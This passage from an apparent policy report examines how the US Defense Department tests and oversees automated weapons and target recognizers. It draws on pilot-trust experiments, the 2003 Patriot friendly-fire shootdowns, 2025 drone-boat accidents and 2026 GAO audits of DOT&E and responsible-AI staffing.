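Workload changed behavior in the Army laboratory's experiment even though stated trust did not. Ranes and colleagues found that aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to turn on the automation when they were working harder. Those who used the automation more also performed better, so accepting the prompt was not necessarily a mistake, but using the automation did not make the work feel easier. In the nine-country survey, respondents changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft. Confidence made them less likely to change their answers. Respondents who failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores.

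In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the same Army laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested whether explanations help people work with automation. Their subjects were 24 Army aviators doing several tasks at once. When a model estimated that an aviator's workload called for it, the automation either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. In some sessions the display explained what the automation was doing and why. Contrary to what many designers expect, the explanations increased workload and did not significantly increase trust, and aviators understood the situation better without them. Letting aviators decide whether to hand over a task improved their calibration and reduced unnecessary monitoring.

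Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving explanations off by default and making them available on request. That is reasonable for a busy cockpit, but it may not apply to someone who has a minute to examine one possible target and wants to know whether the recognizer responded to the vehicle or to the mud behind it.

Displaying the system's confidence has a better record. Taylor describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which users' trust was better calibrated with a continually updated display of the system's confidence than with a single figure for its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of warning that a user's trust needed adjusting, and all four helped. These methods need accurate information about the machine. Displaying the inflated scores from the Air Force's 2021 recognizer would have made overreliance worse. Taylor reports a similar problem with a prototype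 dogfight display that estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The estimate was hard to compute and would be useful only if it was reliable.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tests another approach, an aid that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other work. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program partly funded the research. During live combat maneuvers, pilots with the aid did their other tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. The added trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it. The autonomous agents only appeared to be in control, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether pilots would catch a real agent's mistake.

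### Testing the operator and machine together

When an operator confirms a weapon's targets, the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 calls for depend on her being able to tell when the target recognizer is wrong. To establish whether she can, testers have to measure the operator and the recognizer together rather than separately, because her performance depends on what the recognizer shows her, how often it errs and what else she has to do.

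In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends testing a system both with and without human involvement, including cases in which a person should intervene but doesn't. The department also acknowledges that its models and measures of human-machine teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature", so a program can't adopt a standard test and has to justify its own.

One simple test would count how many of the recognizer's mistakes operators stop. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators stop at least 95 percent of them, testers would need a sample of 59 mistakes, and operators would have to stop every one. If the recognizer is wrong on 1 alarm in 100, testers would have to run about 5,900 alarms to collect that many mistakes. They should also use many operators, because results from one unusually careful soldier would be weak evidence about the rest of the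 Army.

Testers could save time by planting false alarms, but this may make operators seem better at catching mistakes than they would be during a quiet month with an accurate recognizer. Someone who sees a mistake every few minutes will keep looking for the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

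Improving the recognizer can also make its operator less watchful. Suppose 10 percent of alarms are false and the operator approves a tenth of those, so 1 percent of alarms lead to a mistaken attack. Engineers then reduce false alarms to 1 percent of alarms, but the operator checks them less carefully and approves half. Mistaken attacks still fall, to 0.5 percent of alarms, but evaluators who reused her earlier approval rate would estimate 0.1 percent.

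### The dispute over supervision at machine speed

People disagree about whether a supervising human is a real safeguard when a weapon acts within seconds. Skeptics point first to how little time the operator has. If a defensive system detects a missile 21 kilometers away and closing at 700 meters per second, the missile will hit in 30 seconds. If tracking takes 5 seconds and the interceptor must launch 15 seconds before impact, the operator has 10 seconds to decide, or 2 seconds per missile if five arrive together. Respondents in the aircraft experiments had at least 7 seconds, looked at one aircraft at a time and were in no danger.

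In its guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that a missile defense operator may respond too late, trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it. In each case, she fails to supply the judgment she is there to provide. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the usual combat example. Some scholars cited by Kahn and colleagues worry that decision aids will make operators passive recipients of a machine's output, even when they face no incoming threat.

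Defenders of human supervision reply that overreliance is largely a problem of training and procedure, which militaries can correct. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, which gives this view some support. Removing people would also remove their ability to notice something the designers never considered. A commander can also supervise without approving each shot, by restricting the area, setting the confidence threshold and stopping the system after its first mistake.

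An incoming missile limits how long an operator has to decide, and training cannot add time. In offensive targeting, however, commanders often choose the pace. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used its Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders could use some of the time saved to check targets. If their procedures tell staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization rather than with an individual's bias.

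The munition's operator may be a real safeguard when they have a clear picture and a minute to study it, but probably not when they must approve 20 dives in 40 seconds. A program can test this by giving operators a set of correct and false alarms at the pace expected in combat, then comparing the number of mistaken attacks they approve with the number the munition would make alone on the same set. If the two numbers are about the same, safety engineers should not count the operator as a safeguard when they decide how much work the recognizer needs.

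## Accidents and failures in use and in exercises

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, and the soldiers accepted the classifications. The system had been in service for about two decades, and the official inquiries describe in unusual detail how a highly automated weapon could still attack the wrong targets.

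### The Patriot shootdowns

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

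Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

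The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, says the crew had less than 10 seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. The difference matters because a crew can make a radio call in a minute but hardly in 10 seconds.

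US Central Command gave a simpler public explanation. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that a failure of the aircraft's transponder led to the misidentification and that the crew had followed procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and repairing the transponder alone would have left most of them in place.

On April 2, two Patriot batteries mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The public record of this case is much thinner. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the investigation's public summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft. A December 2004 press report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, adds that the findings took more than 20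 months to come out. Without more detail, outsiders cannot divide the blame between the software and the soldiers.

In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

### Warnings from earlier tests

Hawley found that Patriot's main weakness, misclassifying what it tracked, had already appeared in a series of operational tests. Developers did not fully address the problem in later software, and information about it did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires, and officials often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later.

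According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot operators had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If a classifier mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on 1 sortie in 10,000, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but these crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

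The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted IFF, which was known from exercises to perform poorly, and giving aircraft safe return corridors. It also called for better information sharing between air defense units and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. The British recommendations included an IFF check with a controller after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Hawley's team wanted the Army to redesign the operator's role around effective supervision and to train crews to a higher level of expertise.

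The Army then changed Patriot's software, partly to address these problems, and tested it again. Hawley reports that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. The test showed clear problems with operator performance and training, but the people seeking approval to release the software mostly left them out of their request. More testing would not have corrected this omission, because the evidence already existed.

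Friendly fire has also continued in other air defense systems. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Lessons for learned components

Patriot's classifier had no learned component. Engineers wrote its criteria, so the British board could say which ones were too broad and how to correct them. If a munition with a learned recognizer dived at a friendly vehicle, investigators would have no written criteria to examine. They would have to infer the cause from recordings, and engineers would probably have to retrain the recognizer.

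Most of the other lessons apply to learned systems too. Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was hostile, although a broken transponder also sends no reply. A munition that spares vehicles carrying a friendly radio beacon would have the same weakness.

The Army also used Patriot in conditions its automatic procedures did not suit. An approving official should therefore ask whether a unit's mission has changed since testing, even if the software has not. She should also ask for a list of the recognizer's known errors and evidence that operators have heard about them and can catch them.

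### The drone boats off California

Reports of failures in newer systems are mostly shorter and come from journalists. On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy vessel out of a California harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not respond when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added safety procedures.

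The Isegoria blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* quotes a longer account, apparently of the same accident. According to that account, an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the boat out of autonomous mode. The boats then got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode. L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software, responded that the operator was not its employee. If this account is right, the accident began with operator error, but the system's design also let one mistaken message remove a safeguard while a person was close by.

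In July, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. The boats were built by Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, and Reuters obtained videos of the collision. One unnamed person told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

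The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. A department spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". According to two unnamed people, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the department, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

More than a dozen boats running Lattice, the defense company Anduril's control software, had also stopped during a Navy exercise in May. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that the boats idled automatically because they had not followed their instructions, and that towing them ashore took until 9 the next morning. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a post on the blog Law in Action, quotes the Wall Street Journal on a follow-up report in which four sailors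 warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Stopping is an obvious fallback for a boat whose autonomy fails, and it may have prevented something worse in the May exercise. But the idle boats were a hazard to other vessels, and in July a moving boat hit a stalled one. Tests of each boat alone could show that it stops correctly and still miss this danger.

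### Other failures and the replies

Several other failures in 2025 also involved Anduril's products, partly because reporters investigated the company closely that November. The table separates the causes as far as the public accounts allow:

| Failure in 2025 | Reported cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X drone spins and crashes near soldiers in Germany, January | Rotor fault, according to Anduril | Hardware |
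| Lattice boats stop during an exercise, May | Software configuration, according to sailors | Conventional software, as far as is known |
| Towed boat capsizes a support boat, June | Mistaken message, possibly with software failures | Operator error and software |
| Drone boats collide, July | Software failures and human error, according to one unnamed person | Mixed |
| Counter-drone interceptor crashes and starts a 22-acre fire, summer | Not published | Unknown |
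| Fury combat drone suffers engine damage | Mechanical fault | Hardware |
| Two Altius drones crash in Air Force tests, November | Not published | Unknown |

No published account attributes any of these failures to a learned component. That does not rule one out, particularly where the cause is unknown.

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes Altius tests in Florida in which one drone nosedived 8,000 feet and another spiraled to the ground. Anduril called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said failure was a natural and intentional part of testing. An Army spokesperson said that hard landings and system failures can occur when units try new technology, and that Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, heat and at high altitude. According to Sherwood News, Anduril also told the Wall Street Journal, "We do fail… a lot." Anduril's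 chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people look for ways to knock down a company that disrupts an industry.

The companies have a good argument, because a program that never fails in testing may not be testing hard enough. A crash over an empty range can also save lives later if engineers find the cause, fix it and repeat the test. The argument is weaker for a product already in use. Anduril had described Altius as battle-ready and sent it to Ukraine before these tests. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the department announced a further purchase worth up to $50 million. That purchase may have been justified, since part of the contract covered testing, but the public cannot judge this without knowing why the drones crashed.

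No detailed public account of a comparable failure in 2026 had been found by early December. Reporters uncovered several of the 2025 cases through videos and internal documents, so the lack of such accounts is weak evidence of better reliability. Public reports from 2026 do include successes. *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) reports a rescue by a Saronic boat. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) describes a July test in which a Navy unit blew a hole in a decommissioned ship with a BlackSea boat carrying a warhead. The boat worked as designed, but hitting a stationary hulk does not show that a boat can choose the right target.

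### The limits of accident records

Accidents and failures show how systems behave in conditions that testers did not create. Four people told Reuters that Anduril's first Ghost drones in Ukraine struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One of them said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flights. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming and that it had applied the lessons in an updated model. Accidents can also reveal interactions between parts that each seemed acceptable, as when the Tornado's silent IFF failure combined with Patriot's broad criteria.

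Accidents are much less useful for estimating how often a system fails. Patriot's two shootdowns made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements by US units, but there was about one shootdown for every 20,500 coalition sorties. A commander can use the first figure to see how often firing was a mistake, and a pilot can use the second as a rough estimate of the danger, although many sorties probably never came near a battery. If the danger were the same in peacetime, a test with 1,000 friendly sorties would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing a shootdown.

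For most newer systems, nobody outside the programs can calculate either kind of rate. Anduril said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. The drones crashed about once per 1,000 hours if the two November crashes were the only ones, but ten times as often if there were 18 others. A comparison with crewed vehicles would also require their accident rate in similar work. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) points out that people often cause collisions too.

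Public databases can add their own errors. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, calls the drone-boat accidents "AI-related", but the reported causes do not establish this. AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* lists Patriot as an AI system that the Navy deployed, although it belonged to the Army and used programmed criteria. A count of such entries could reflect press coverage and labeling habits rather than failures of learned components.

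### A useful incident record

Aviation has better practices to copy. It classifies accidents by severity, and *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy's count in Class A, the most serious class, reached a ten-year high. The services also calculate accidents per 100,000 flight hours, which helps show whether accidents rose because flying became more dangerous or because there was more of it. Class A covers deaths and the costliest damage, so a cheap drone could crash repeatedly without adding to the count. A record for autonomous systems therefore needs to include low-cost failures that reveal dangerous behavior.

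A record of accidents and failures should also include near misses. In US civil aviation, pilots and controllers can report them confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use these reports to punish the people who send them. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often near misses occur, but the reports can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Patriot's misclassifications in testing were such warnings. Companies may need similar protection, since a contractor that expects to lose its contract after reporting a failure has a reason to keep quiet.

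For each accident or near miss, a useful record would hold:

- the versions of the model and other software, and any changes since the last test;
- the approved operating envelope and the actual conditions, including enemy action;
- the sensor data, the model's scores and the action it took;
- every command, the system's mode, what the operator could see and how long she had to act;
- any intervention by an operator or runtime monitor that prevented harm;
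- separate findings on hardware, conventional software, operator error and learned components, with the evidence and the investigators' confidence in each;
- the repair, and the results when testers repeated the conditions.

Programs would also have to log uneventful use, because a failure rate cannot be calculated from incident reports alone. For the munition, they would have to record flights, objects viewed and alarms, as well as mistaken attacks. Since the munition destroys itself when it attacks, it would have to transmit its last images and scores before impact. An enemy may jam the data link or use it to locate the munition, so some attacks would leave only a partial record.

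The department has good reason to classify some of this, because an enemy could exploit a list of conditions in which a recognizer fails. It could still give cleared testers and accrediting officials the full record and publish a shorter account. Britain did something similar after the Tornado accident. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* explains that Parliament receives a plain-language summary after a full inquiry into a serious aircraft accident. A central collection, such as the incident repository proposed in the Senate, would be most useful if it held the same information for every service and let officials compare failures across programs.

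## Audits of the department's capacity to test and oversee

An incident record is useful only if the department has people to study it and enough authority to act on what they find. The same is true of independent test images, adaptive opponents and most other evidence an approving official might ask for. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published reviews of DOT&E and the office that promotes responsible use of AI, both of which are supposed to help. The auditors examined staffing, meetings, unfinished tasks and officials' accounts of their own work, but did not test any weapons.

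### The responsible AI tenets

In February 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memo that set out six tenets for putting them into practice:

- **governance**, meaning oversight bodies and processes across the department;
- **warfighter trust**, built through training, testing and real-time monitoring;
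- **product and acquisition lifecycle**, meaning risk management from design through use;
- **requirements validation**, so that the documents defining a system reflect the principles;
- **a responsible AI ecosystem**, meaning cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- **an AI workforce** that understands the technology.

For the imagined munition, the service might apply the requirements tenet by writing down a maximum false-alarm rate before it hires a contractor. Under the trust tenet, someone would check after fielding whether the recognizer still meets that rate.

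According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the department turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry out most of the work.

The tenets have less force than the directives and manuals. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She said the memo was not a department instruction, though the department had signaled that its staff should follow it. Directive 3000.09 already sets firmer rules for weapons that need senior review, so the tenets matter most for other systems, such as software that suggests targets to a person.

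### Ten officials on ten projects

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as June 12 to August 14, 2025, and reports these answers:

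| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 said that none were |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies set up or begun in guidance | 9 of 10 |
| Oversight activities set up or begun in guidance | 7 of 10 |

The six officials who had identified risks may be better prepared than the four who had not. Any system that identifies targets carries some operational risk, so a team that has found none may be at an early stage or may not have looked hard enough. Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage.

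The four answers about requirements are harder to interpret, because a project could have strict accuracy requirements that nobody had compared with the tenets, or it could have no useful requirements. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a clearer concern. If the person answering for a project does not know whether anyone will monitor its outputs, the project has probably not settled who will do it and who will pay. Distribution shift could then make a recognizer worse for months before anyone noticed.

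GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026. The sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the true share. The survey shows that these gaps exist in some projects, but not how common they are or whether they are worse in weapons than in office software. It predates the January 2026 AI strategy, so it does not measure that strategy's effects.

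The officials were describing their own projects, so their unfavorable answers are more believable than their favorable ones. An official has little reason to falsely report that a safeguard is missing, but may sincerely report an oversight body that exists in guidance and has never stopped anything.

### Vacant posts and a lapsed council

According to GAO staffing figures that do not depend on a sample, the department authorized ten positions for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of effort remained incomplete in April 2026, about four years after the plan.

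The division also runs a working council where the services discuss shared problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said this was because the staff had other priorities, including guidance for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, lists some of the difficulties that components reported in the review. Air Force officials had trouble getting other components' practices while they built their own oversight structure, and responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to a Marine Corps response. The lack of tools on classified systems could directly affect weapons, since much of the data on enemy vehicles is classified.

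Because the services have their own test organizations, the seven vacancies in this division reduce the help those organizations get with methods and tools, not the number of people testing weapons. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That is mostly right for the munition, because a tester who measures false alarms over unfamiliar ground is already following the tenets.

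GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter that sets its duties and how often it meets. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email, but KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by October 22. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the first is to define which organizations handle which parts of AI collaboration, and the second is to assign someone to identify the AI workforce, with a timeline. GAO had examined that workforce in December 2023. Until the department knows who its AI specialists are, it cannot tell whether it has enough testers who understand machine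 learning, or move them to the programs that need them.

In August 2025, the department made the CDAO report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. The same official is now responsible for spreading AI quickly, overseeing developmental testing, and giving one of the three approvals that an autonomous weapon needs before formal development. Combining these roles may improve coordination, but it makes an outside evaluator more important.

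### Gaps that remain since 2023

In 2023, a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing AI. The department has since issued written methods for testing at least some machine-learned components, but testers still need staff, test ranges and data to apply them.

GAO compared the department's test policies with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, collect user feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product that engineers update with real data. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major programs and for the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototyping and fielding, mostly did not. These two routes account for most weapons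 spending, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

Early and repeated testing matters more for a learned recognizer than for a conventional missile, because developers make some of the recognizer's most important design decisions when they choose and label the training images. A tester who joins later can still find that the images contain no snow, but correcting the omission then requires another round of collection, training and testing. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which would have had the Navy require test plans to formalize continuing input from users. The Navy argued that its policy already directs programs to work with fleet operators.

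Collins (2026), in *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels*, reports that the Navy had no plan to replace its aging self-defense test ship. Because crews operate the ship remotely, testers can safely fire missiles toward it to see whether its defenses stop them. Such tests are one of the main checks on ship defenses that are exempt from the senior review. The Navy also paid for digital test tools program by program. Under that arrangement, no single program has much reason to pay for a shared tool, such as a simulator of coastal clutter that could serve several recognizers.

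### Access to vendors' models and training data

In GAO's 2025 survey, as Bot Mutiny reports, an Air Force response stated that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. How much this limits testing depends on what the contractor withholds:

| What the contractor provides | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| A sealed model that returns answers and scores | Run their own images, measure errors and calibration, and repeat Shaya's test with the vehicle blanked out |
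| The model's parameters and internal values | Attempt proofs of robustness, and trace a mistake in flight to perception or to a later step |
| The training images, labels and training history | Look for wrong labels and tampering, compare the images with the operating envelope, and keep duplicates out of the test set |

Independent testers can test even a sealed model, but it may contain a poisoned response that none of them thinks to trigger. Without the training images, they also cannot tell whether their test images are new or nearly the same as those used in training.

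Contractors have reasons to refuse, since the images and parameters may be the most valuable things they own and a leak would help competitors and enemies. The department could meet part of this objection by examining the material on the contractor's premises, under a license limited to testing. It would have to negotiate that license before awarding the contract, while other companies are still competing for it.

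The department has a poor record of planning for intellectual property, even for conventional weapons. MeriTalk describes a GAO review in which none of five weapon programs fully met the department's own requirements for intellectual property strategies. By law, the department can use data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not detailed manufacturing or process data. A contractor could argue that training images and settings are process data because it uses them to make the model. A contract that names them would avoid that dispute.

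GAO lists data rights and monitoring among the long-standing difficulties in government AI purchases. It is also concerned that vendors may train their systems on flawed data and that performance may degrade. ExecutiveGov reports that the department is among the agencies that do not collect lessons from these purchases. A program office that negotiates good access terms with one vendor may therefore have no way to share them with other offices.

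### The cuts to DOT&E

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office previously had 94 people, 82 of them civilians. The order also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

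GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, examines the results. GAO counts authorized civilian positions, including vacant ones, so its figures show a steeper fall, from 126 to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The number of programs on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021.

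Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, or because DOT&E judged that they no longer needed oversight, so the cuts did not cause all of that fall. The shorter list also makes the increase in workload look smaller. With 82 civilians and 265 programs, the office had about 3.2 programs per civilian. With 45 and 173, it had about 3.8, an increase of nearly a fifth, without counting the loss of contractors. If the list had stayed at 265, the figure would have been 5.9.

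DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs to cover, often outside their own fields. They also said the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for uncrewed systems because they depend on navigation signals and data links that an enemy will try to jam. The personnel records support the officers' account, although the officers have an interest in a larger staff. GAO concluded that weapons with "undocumented shortfalls" were more likely to reach troops. It did not identify any such weapon, but an office with fewer evaluators would also be less likely to find one.

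In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the faster, middle-tier acquisition programs, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programs. Action officers warned that the services could use fast acquisition pathways to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires.

The imagined munition could easily escape DOT&E's oversight. The law requires DOT&E to oversee programs that spend more than $525 million on research and development, in 2020 dollars, or are likely to spend more than $3 billion on procurement, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). If a service bought 20,000 munitions at $50,000 each, it would spend $1 billion, which is below the procurement threshold. DOT&E could still add the program to its list, but an office loses this kind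 of discretionary work when its leaders confine it to its statutory duties.

Unnamed sources in the same article gave another motive for the cuts. They said senior leaders were frustrated by DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, because the leaders feared delay and extra cost. The sources' account is unconfirmed, and Hegseth's order gives only efficiency as a reason. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The services still have their own test teams, but those teams belong to the organizations that want the weapons.

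DOT&E's budget may be cut further. Lebanon24, in an Arabic summary of a Responsible Statecraft article, reports that the department proposed cutting it by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the cut after the 2025 order at nearly 80 percent. The two figures may have different baseline years, so they cannot safely be combined.

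By August 2026, DOT&E had also moved its annual reports behind a login that requires a department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble years of unclassified findings into a profile of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible for future reports, but the restriction comes late for old ones, which anyone could have copied and which the watchdog group POGO has archived publicly. Members of Congress objected, pointing out that the law requires DOT&E to publish the annual reports. The department could protect details by publishing a shorter version that names each deficiency without explaining how to exploit it.

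### The value of an independent evaluator

The program office wants the munition to stay on schedule, the contractor wants to sell it, and the unit wants a weapon it believes it needs. The evidence can be biased toward approval even if all of them are honest. Suppose the munition fails on 6 of 30 test flights, and the program office argues that faulty range equipment caused four of the failures. If the evaluators exclude those four flights, the failure rate drops from 20 percent to 2 in 26, or under 8 percent. Even if the equipment was faulty, the lower rate may be misleading if nobody checked the equipment as carefully on the 24 successful flights.

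A recommendation from an evaluator who wants approval is also less informative. Suppose half the munitions submitted for approval are good enough. An independent evaluator recommends 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones, so a munition she recommends has a 90 percent chance of being good. An evaluator who wants approval recommends 98 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones, so his recommendation raises the chance only from 50 to 62 percent. But his rare objections are right about 95 percent of the time, so an official should take them very seriously.

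Critics of independent testing argue that the evaluators do not suffer the consequences of delay, while troops may be fighting without the weapon as testers ask for another month of testing. Delay can do real harm, which is a good reason to separate the evaluation from the decision. DOT&E reports how a weapon performed in testing, and other officials decide whether to field it. They can accept a munition that fails too often because the alternative is worse, but they must know the failure rate when they do so.

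Evaluators' rank also affects their influence. The 2025 order removed DOT&E's senior civilian deputies. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quote GAO's finding that these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A mid-level evaluator can report that a recognizer fails in snow, but she may have trouble getting a general to postpone fielding because of it.

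### Institutional requirements

The reviews imply several things that the department would need before an official could rely on its evidence about learned components:

- **Someone to monitor each fielded model**, with a budget, named before approval. Three of GAO's ten officials did not know whether monitoring would happen.
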